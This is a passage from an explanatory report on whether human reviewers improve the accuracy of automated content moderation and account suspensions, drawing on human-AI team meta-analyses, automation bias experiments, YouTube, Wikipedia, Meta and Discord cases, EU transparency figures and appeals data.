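*g* = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the task was to choose between fixed options, as reviewers do, it was −0.27.

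People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
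| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases and the final decisions were wrong in 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, people added four more errors per 100 cases than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling an AI that is better at it.

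These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong.

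The finding suggests that human review of account changes is most likely to improve overall accuracy where trained reviewers are better than the model, and may lower it where the model is better. A company can find out which is better by having reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendations. The sample should come from the review queue, because a model that is excellent on obvious scammers may do much worse on the doubtful accounts it sends to reviewers.

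However, the two meta-analyses are not enough to decide whether to have a review step. Both compare average performance, but a company may accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer wrongful suspensions. The experiments also differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

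### What separates the studies

The table compares four of the tasks, including the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues from the previous section. The last two columns are the nearest equivalents of the catch rate and the false override rate.

| Study | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice not followed | Correct advice not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students monitoring a simulated flight | 6% | 35% | 6% |
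| Mishra and colleagues | People with some car-buying experience judging prices | 25% | 39% | 28% |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers checking emissions figures | 57% | 31% to 82%, depending on the error | 79% on one difficult table |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners handling cases with a mandatory label | Unknown | 43% | Less than 34% |

The results differ partly because some reviewers had independent evidence about the case and others did not. The call screeners heard the allegation themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were not. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a major reason the screeners could correct the scores. A reviewer who sees only the score and a few recent posts has no independent evidence. If the model and the reviewer both rely on the same faulty account history, the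 reviewer cannot catch the error.

But good evidence only helps people who use it. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and still followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. Their joystick task demanded constant attention, so many may not have looked at the gauges. Skitka distinguishes this from cases where people notice the contradicting evidence but give it less weight than the computer's advice. The remedy depends on which is happening. A reviewer who never opens the account history may need more time or a screen that displays the history automatically. A reviewer who reads it and still defers to the score needs a reason to trust their own judgement.

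Expertise helps when it covers the particular error. The crowdworkers could compare two numbers, but they did not know the accounting rules. The call screeners had made the same decisions before the county introduced the scoring tool, so they already knew how to read the records. Experts still miss errors, especially at the edge of what they know. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give the example of an experienced software developer who uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An experienced spam reviewer who moves to account recovery could be in a similar position.

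De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. In the emissions experiment, however, whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all correct hardly affected how participants treated the rest. Some participants probably did not recognise the errors, so they could not learn from them. Reviewers of suspensions often don't recognise errors either, because of the selective labels problem.

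The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was only £0.75, and money cannot help people apply a rule they do not understand. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help either.

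Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly test scenarios in cockpits with modern electronic displays. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful but be hard to instil by instruction, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there. A reviewer's account of why they approved a suspension may be similarly unreliable.

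The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that how strong automation bias is, and how long it persists, appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The catch rate in one review queue may therefore not predict the rate in another very well, even within the same company. For example, reviewers who reliably notice stolen profile pictures may still approve most wrongful password resets.

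### Can volunteers stand in for paid reviewers?

Most of these participants were students or crowdworkers. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures had a short tutorial and were paid £1.95 to check ten tables. Professional reviewers have more training, know the platform's rules and may handle the same kind of case every day. This should help them catch errors that require understanding a rule, which the crowdworkers were worst at catching.

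Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. They treat this result as exploratory because crowdworkers may also have done different tasks. The 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participants. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be especially open to an AI's suggestions, and that specialists might depart from them more often.

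In other ways, volunteers may do better than employees would. They work for minutes or perhaps an hour, and Beck and colleagues note that their ten-table task may have been too short for fatigue to show. Several participants wrote to say they had enjoyed the work or found it worthwhile. More than half of the scored suggestions in that experiment were wrong, so anyone paying attention would see an error every minute or two. In a queue where the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer might see only one error in twenty cases.

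The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes errors easy or hard to catch than about how many a company's reviewers will catch. Reviewers will probably notice a wrong date more easily than a misapplied rule, and seeing the recommendation first will probably pull their judgements towards it. The 35% catch rate came from students in a flight simulator and can't be assumed to hold for a company's reviewers.

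Short experiments also cannot show how years of working with AI affect a reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue, from earlier research rather than a new experiment, that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The argument matters for the child-welfare study, the most encouraging evidence, because those screeners had learned their job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started afterwards would have done as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

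## Does human review make moderation more accurate?

Experiments show how people respond to an AI system's advice, but a company also needs to know how adding or removing reviewers affects its real decisions. Random assignment would answer this best, but the evidence from working platforms is less controlled. It comes from a few months when YouTube had to operate without many of its reviewers, from volunteer editors on Wikipedia, and from figures that companies publish about themselves. Nearly all of it concerns videos, posts and edits rather than account changes.

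### YouTube's automated spring

YouTube's software normally detects videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers. In early 2020, reviewers were sent home because of the pandemic and could not do the work there without the risk of exposing users' data and sensitive videos. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube chose to let its software remove videos without review, knowing that some of them would be videos that had not broken the rules. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

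From April to June, the first full quarter under this arrangement, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than in any earlier quarter. The total for January to March was 6.1 million according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, or 5.6 million according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The table shows what happened to appeals. Its 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), and its 2020 counts come from The Verge (2020).

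| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 108,779 | 166,000 | Over 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | Just over 41,000 | Over 160,000 |
| Overturn rate | 22% | 25% | About 50% |

Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters of 2020, but the overturn rate doubled. The later quarter had about 159,000 more appeals and 119,000 more reinstatements than the earlier one, a ratio of 75%. Many of the additional removals that users contested were apparently wrong.

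Some of the rise may have other causes. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos it removed without review, so creators who knew they had broken a rule had less reason to appeal, which by itself would raise the overturn rate. YouTube also put extra staff on appeals, and some reinstatements came from appeals made in the previous quarter. But fewer hopeless appeals cannot explain why the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled while removals only about doubled.

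YouTube changed its standards at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much of the increase came from the lack of reviewers. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy to miss fewer dangerous videos, and removals in those areas more than tripled. If YouTube had kept its old standards and left doubtful videos up without review, it would have made fewer wrongful removals, but more violations would have stayed online.

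YouTube's description of its ordinary work is perhaps better evidence that reviewers matter. Every quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged, so they clearly do not agree with every flag. However, a flag may mean only that a video should be reviewed, so clearing the video is not necessarily rejecting a recommendation to remove it. YouTube also does not say how many flagged videos reviewers saw, or how many of the cleared ones were harmless. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a catch rate or a false override rate.

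The reviewers' return does not provide a clean second test, because YouTube brought them back gradually and sent them first to the areas where they would have the most impact. Later figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Google's *Transparency Report* gives 369,398 appealed videos for one later quarter, more than in the spring of automated moderation, so a large number of appeals does not show that reviewers are absent. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists software bug corrections to the reinstatement figures for one quarter of 2023, along with changes to policies and counting rules.

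Instagram cut its capacity to hear appeals that same spring, which makes its figures look like the opposite result. EFF reports that users appealed around 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second, although Instagram still removed more than 380,000 such posts. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, because it also falls when fewer removals are appealed.

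In October 2023, after the war between Israel and Hamas began, Meta made a choice like YouTube's. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the company temporarily lowered the confidence its models needed before removing posts from Israel and Gaza. Software removed a video of a strike near Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. The paper also describes a change toward more human review. After Instagram improved its recognition of posts about breast cancer, over 30 days it sent reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. The paper does not give the reviewers' decisions, so it does not show whether the additional review made moderation more accurate.

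### Warnings beside Wikipedia edits

YouTube removed people from a largely automated process. On Wikipedia, where volunteers check one another's edits, researchers could measure how an automated warning changes what people do. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A model scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. Editors who have switched on the feature see a coloured flag beside edits that score above certain thresholds, marking them as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. They can then revert a flagged edit, restoring the earlier version of the page.

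TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. An edit that scores just above a threshold should be about as good as one that scores just below it, but only the higher-scoring edit gets the flag. A jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. The researchers looked only at edits within 0.03 of a threshold and counted those that another person reverted within 48 hours.

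On English Wikipedia, the estimated chance of a revert jumped from under 6% to about 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold, and from about 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" one. Editors treated nearly identical edits very differently because the edits fell on different sides of a threshold set by the software's designers. They still left more than half of the edits just above the "likely damaging" threshold in place, although some may have survived because nobody looked at them.

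The effect also depended on who had made the edit:

| Flag | Editor | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
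| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, people were much more suspicious of unregistered editors, whom Wikipedia identifies by an internet address. The flag drew attention to bad edits by registered users too. At the "likely damaging" threshold, it reduced the gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to about 6, even though the model was biased against unregistered editors.

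Newcomers did worse. Most committed editors soon create a user page, a kind of profile, so a registered editor without one is probably new. The "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between editors with and without a user page from under 2 points to nearly 11. The model is biased against people without user pages, so their flagged edits may have been less harmful than other flagged edits. Or reviewers may have already been suspicious of editors without a page, and the flag confirmed their suspicion. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Many edits that just reach this threshold come from well-meaning beginners, and earlier research found that newcomers often leave after a revert.

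TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether the flags made reverts more accurate by counting "controversial" reverts, which a third editor later undid. For unregistered editors, the flag lowered the share of controversial reverts from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the "very likely damaging" threshold. They found no clear change for editors without user pages.

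This is modest evidence of better decisions. Like the overturn rate on appeal, the measure misses every wrongful revert that nobody contests. The third editor may also have seen the flag and been more willing to let the revert stand because of it. On some editions, automated programs revert edits that reach the highest threshold, which makes the results there less reliable. The design compares edits on either side of a threshold, so it cannot show whether Wikipedia as a whole became more accurate after introducing the flags.

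The study suggests that when a company sends accounts scoring above 0.80 to a review queue, crossing that threshold can itself change the outcome. It may make reviewers fairer to some users and harsher to others, which an overall error rate would not show.

### A reviewer's mistake, copied by a machine

People can also introduce errors that software then repeats. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that parodied the crest of Colombia's national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user posted it in September 2020, and it broke none of Meta's rules. But a reviewer wrongly added it to a Media Matching Service bank for criminal organisations. These banks are collections of images that Meta's software looks for across the platform. In January 2022 the software found the post and removed it, along with other copies of the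 cartoon.

To prevent this, Meta said it required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this type of bank. Either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard did not work as described. A second reviewer gives little protection if both misunderstand the same rule, or if the drawing looks like a violation to anyone who sees it without the political context.

Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers reversed 210. Meta later accepted that the cartoon should not have been in the bank, so this is a rare case in which the right answer is known for a whole set of real decisions. Reviewers caught 98% of the errors they saw. That figure can't be generalized to an ordinary review queue, because it comes from one image and reviewers knew from the appeals that someone disputed the removal. In one of the other five appeals, which reached the Board, a reviewer upheld the removal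 under a different rule, against inciting violence, which the post had not broken either.

The 210 reversals did not stop the software. Meta's system for detecting banked images with many successful appeals alerted the company's engineers around the time of the removals, but the image was still in the bank a month later. Meta restored the remaining posts and withdrew the resulting strikes and feature limits only after the Board raised the case. Because strikes can lead to the loss of an account, one reviewer's mistaken decision about a drawing could have contributed to account changes for other users.

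Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals are the only public indication of their scale. The company also did not measure how accurate the banks were for each of its rules. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later reported that the company was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find recurring errors.

The case makes it harder to compare "human" and "automated" decisions, because these removals would be logged as automated even though a person's judgement was behind them. If reviewers' decisions also train a model, their errors can spread less visibly, because there is no single entry to delete.

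### Meta's case for AI-first enforcement

In 2026, Meta argued that newer AI systems make better decisions than its reviewers. It announced in March that, in early tests, AI had caught twice as much rule-breaking adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while reducing "the rate of mistakes by more than 60%". In July, The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reported a broader comparison from a company spokesman, Daniel Roberts, who said the new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations.

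If these figures are right, the AI caught more violations and punished fewer innocent people. That would answer the usual objection that catching more violations means punishing more innocent people. The result is plausible, given how quickly the models have improved and how repetitive much moderation work is.

But Meta has not published the tests. It does not say how many posts they included, in which languages, how it chose them, how many broke the rules, or how clear-cut the violations were. The July figures are not tied to a named type of violation, and Roberts did not say whether they cover decisions about accounts. He said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* had asked about, so those cases are not evidence against the new systems.

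The twofold gain in solicitation cases could come largely from wider coverage rather than better judgment of each case. Software can examine every message, while reviewers see only what other software or users send them. If coverage explains the gain, the best arrangement might be for AI to find the cases and reviewers to decide them.

The word "mistake" could mean a wrongful removal, a missed violation or either. A reduction in the *rate* of mistakes also depends on what Meta divided them by. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. That share of wrongful removals is roughly consistent with Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which puts correct removals by people and software together at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. An AI system that catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals would correctly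 remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87, so about one removal in 12 would still be a mistake.

Measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, the test measures agreement with them, and their labels can change. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because changes in training and working methods led reviewers to label the samples differently, so nudity itself may not have increased. Meta plans to use AI in these measurements too, which could hide errors that the measuring system shares with the one it is checking.

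Meta compared AI with people but did not report how accurate AI is when a reviewer checks its recommendations, which is the result most relevant to a review step. The AI alone could be more accurate than reviewers alone or the two together, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average when the AI was more accurate than the people. Or reviewers could catch some of the errors the AI still makes. Finding out would require testing the AI alone, reviewers alone and the two together.

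Meta says AI will take over only when it has consistently performed better than the existing systems in all the company's tests. This rule is reasonable and stricter than requiring better average accuracy. But the existing systems are the wrong benchmark if a better-designed review step would beat them, and outsiders can't check whether Meta has followed the rule.

Tests before deployment also reveal little about sudden failures. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. It did not say which system failed or who noticed. Reviewers who usually add little to accuracy might still be worth keeping if they spot such a fault early, but the benefit would barely show in a quarterly average.

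### Error rates in EU transparency reports

Platforms publish accuracy figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, which should make claims like Meta's easier to check. Large platforms have had to use a common template for these figures since the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the template, from services run by eight social media companies. The platforms reported three measures: accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision (the share of the system's positive decisions, such as removals, that were right) and recall (the share of violations that the system caught).

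| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures show that when violations are rare, a moderation system can be highly accurate and still miss almost all of them. The system's recall was 0.15%, meaning it caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. If the three figures describe the same set of videos, about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube's automated moderation of ads, which it reported separately, had a recall of 99.96%. The difference probably reflects what YouTube measured more than how well the two systems work.

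Snapchat's figures are inconsistent in another way. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, but its precision of 94% and recall of 95% would imply an accuracy of at least about 89% if all three were measured on the same set of decisions. The accuracy would be higher still if that set contained many harmless posts that the system left alone. Snapchat may have averaged results from several countries or used different samples for the three measures.

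TikTok's recall of 93.8% matches another number the company published. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. This may be a coincidence, but if TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that both software and people missed.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported about 112 million removals and said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct. Its moderation staff for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026). The implied error rate tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, as reviewers left, but TikTok counted comments for the first time in the second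 half of 2025, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Even so, if 2.4% of roughly 105 million automated removals were wrong, TikTok's software made about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months.

A more basic limitation of the reports is that they give no error rate for human reviewers, because the law requires accuracy figures only for automated systems. Facebook's automated precision was 96%, while Meta put the precision of all Facebook removals, including human ones, at just over 90%, but this gap isn't reliable evidence that reviewers make many more wrongful removals than software. The 96% figure comes from a six-month EU report on European languages, while the overall figure is worldwide and covers three months. Meta may also have judged the two samples differently.

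The EU's public database does not allow a better comparison of human and automated decisions, because differences between its records would reflect how platforms file them. Platforms must file their statements of reasons there, including any use of automation. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements from the same six months and found that they often contradicted the reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but classified none of their statements as fully automated. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, although it supposedly made nearly all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. LinkedIn reported about 4 million removals and other actions on its own initiative under its terms, but filed only 150,000 statements for them.

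The remaining evidence is reversals, which also mix the two kinds of decision. Platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Some of those decisions were correct when the platform made them. Snap, for example, also overturns decisions if its policy has since changed.

Appeals to an outside body can reveal errors that don't appear in a platform's own figures, including decisions to leave content up. Courthouse News reports that between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove content reported as hate speech. The centre overturned 70% of the refusals, including 83% of TikTok's. Contested cases like these are not typical, but the rates are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in the transparency reports unless the reports' samples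 contain few such difficult posts, or the platforms and the centre apply the same rules differently.

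## Do appeals to a person correct wrongful account decisions?

An appeal corrects a wrongful suspension only if the user files it, the reviewer recognises the mistake and the company restores the account. In the earlier example, 300 honest users remained suspended after the first review. If 60% of them appeal and 70% of those succeed, 126 get their accounts back and 174 do not. If only 20% appeal and the success rate stays the same, 42 get their accounts back.

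Companies rarely publish the numbers needed for this calculation on real accounts. Most public evidence comes from disputed cases, company statements and court rulings, which can show how appeals go wrong but not how often.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on the permanent disabling of an account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not act on either threat until the journalist complained to employees she knew, who escalated the matter to internal teams twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a different post that insulted her and gave the account a strike. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second. The Board agreed with the ban.

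The first escalated review therefore left a dangerous account open, the opposite of a wrongful ban. The Board's decision does not make clear whether the first team saw the threats and misjudged them or looked only at the post it was sent. Better guidance would help with the first problem, but the second would require the team to look at more of the account. The Board suspects that vague guidance contributed. Meta's reviewers weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", and the Board warns that such open-ended factors can lead two reviewers to different outcomes on the same facts.

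The case is weak evidence of how often Meta bans innocent people, because Meta selected it and referred it to the Board, the account holder made no statement, and the evidence against him was strong. The Board also received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, largely from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them. Some users had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support from an agent, and still got no meaningful help.

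Many commenters also complained that Meta had denied their appeals within moments. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal. The commenters chose to write in, nobody checked their stories, and some of them may have broken the rules. But their comments match a stream of complaints that the Board has received since 2020 and has no authority to take up as cases.

The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. One is that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same inputs through the same automated process again. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire", and wants companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation is enough for a ban. It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It also did not find that Meta's own appeals repeat the same automated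 process on the same inputs.

A company could follow this principle by changing either the review process or the information reviewed. Having a person read the same case file changes only the process, while having an AI system read the user's explanation adds new information. The Board accepts that AI can make appeals more accurate in this second way. Which change helps depends on why the first decision was wrong. If a model mistook satire for a threat, a person may see the joke in the same post. But if a hijacker used the account to post illegal material, the post does break the rules, and a reviewer who sees only the post will uphold the ban. The owner needs a way to explain that someone else was using the account.

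Users also need to know what they are contesting. The Board found that Meta lists five strikes on one page and ten on another as the threshold for a possible 30-day block on creating content. Meta also told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only restriction it imposes before disabling an account is on live broadcasting, which requires more than 1,000 followers. A reviewer who thinks a user did something wrong but did not deserve a permanent ban therefore seems to have no suitable penalty to impose instead.

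In a newer case, a person was involved from the start. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. Two users reported it for hateful conduct. A human reviewer decided that the picture broke a different rule, against supporting dangerous organisations, and Meta disabled the account, which had posted nothing else. Meta referred this case to the Board too, and the user had not appealed. The Board therefore cannot learn from either case what happens when an innocent user contests an automated ban.

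### Who decides Meta's appeals?

In its March 2026 description of AI-first enforcement, Meta lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of its expert teams. The Next Web reports that Meta planned that month to give AI more power to handle appeals as well as bans, and that months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. These accounts could both be true if software rejects most appeals and people decide only those that reach a last stage. Meta's description does not define "final" or give the number of users who reach that stage.

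Some users describe appeals that ended too quickly for anyone to have studied them. In September 2026, Meta shut down Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's Instagram account and her 20-year-old Facebook profile. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on The Canadian Press and CBC News, recounts that within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She could reach chatbots but no person.

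TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* blames Meta's AI for closing the woman's case. The speed makes that likely but doesn't prove it, since a hurried reviewer can also reject an appeal in a few minutes, and some rule may have made her ineligible for review before anyone looked. A long wait doesn't prove that a person was involved either. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta refused her appeal. It may have spent that week with a careful reviewer or in a queue for software.

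The case of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, is better evidence that the ordinary appeals process can fail. According to The Next Web's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the U.S. Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Even a successful appeal may not last. An influencer in the same investigation got an account back, lost it again days later over copyright and then recovered it once more.

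These are only a few cases, and journalists have good reason to choose clear mistakes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but a signature does not show that the signer lost an account, let alone wrongly. Meta replied that older tools had banned the five accounts the *Times* raised, but it did not say who or what rejected the appeals.

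Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many users appeal against disabled accounts, how many of those appeals a person opens, how long that person spends on each and how many succeed. The Board's list of statistics that platforms should publish covers how many accounts a platform disables, under which rules, at which governments' request and with what referrals to the police, but it includes none of these figures on appeals.

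The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. These figures don't show whether a person read any given complaint, but a median of a few seconds for complaints about suspensions would be much stronger evidence of automatic rejection than one user's experience.

### Cleared by reviewers, still banned

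In July 2026, Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, admitted that it had wrongly banned thousands of people over harmless pictures such as chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. According to the company, reviewers had rejected the recommendations to ban these users.

Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company acknowledged that this matching can produce false alarms and said that staff therefore always review flagged content before the company takes any action. During the review, users are supposed to keep their accounts but be unable to upload anything. A bug banned them instead, and prevented the bans from ending automatically even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts".

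Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before the statement, and another 200 over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the figures at about 8,000 and 200. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* summarises the events in the same way. Discord said it had restored everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a user-added note beneath the company's post disputes this.

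If Discord's explanation is right, reviewers correctly cleared about 8,400 accounts, but a bug kept the bans in place. This figure would not show what share of wrongful bans reviewers caught, because it would leave out innocent users whom they mistakenly found guilty. There is no public count of those users.

A company that judged its review step by the reviewers' decisions would have missed this problem, because it would have seen thousands of false alarms correctly dismissed. To find the fault, Discord needed to compare those decisions with the state of each account, for example with a daily list of accounts that reviewers had cleared but that still could not log in. Seeded cases would also reveal the fault if the company followed them until the test account worked again, instead of stopping at the reviewer's decision.

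The fault at Discord lasted about two months. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company noticed it only after the weekend in which it banned 200 users. One of them said a Minecraft screenshot had led Discord to permanently suspend the account for child sexual abuse material. An accusation like that may deter people from complaining publicly, which makes public complaints a poor way to detect such mistakes.

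Dellinger also notes that Discord avoided calling the system AI, although the company has written elsewhere about using machine learning to find child abuse material. The matching software may be much simpler than a model that scores accounts, but that matters little here. The failure occurred in applying the reviewer's decision to the account, so the same bug could follow a recommendation from any kind of system.

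### Counting successful appeals

Across the EU, platforms have reversed about 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or about 30%. But users can appeal anything from the loss of an account to the hiding of a single comment, and comments vastly outnumber accounts. The overturn rate for suspensions could therefore be much higher or lower than 30% without noticeably changing the overall rate. The rate also depends on who appeals and how well the second reviewer judges.

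Outside bodies give a more independent view. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can take a dispute to a certified body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could see the content and decide on the merits. When a platform does not send the content, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour, which is not evidence of whether the platform's original decision was right.

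Counting default reversals together with reversals made after examining the case can greatly inflate the apparent error rate. Suppose an outside body closes 1,000 cases, overturning 500 decisions by default and 59% of the 500 it examines. It will have overturned 795 decisions, or almost 80%, but found that the platform made a mistake in only 295 of them.

Suspensions are particularly difficult for an outside body to judge. It may need only the post and the rule to review a removed post, but to review a suspension it may also need the strike history, the earlier posts and any signs that someone else had logged in. The user often cannot supply these because the suspension blocks access to them. Since the body's decisions do not bind the platform, the account can also stay suspended after the body rules in the user's favor.

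Companies that sell AI systems also ban customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals in its Transparency Hub. Dividing successful appeals by bans gives the share of bans that the company later judged wrong. The real share of wrongful bans could be much larger, since some people open another account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. A low overturn rate could also mean that the bans were accurate, that many guilty users appealed or that the company is reluctant to reverse its decisions. Distinguishing these explanations would require re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

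### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

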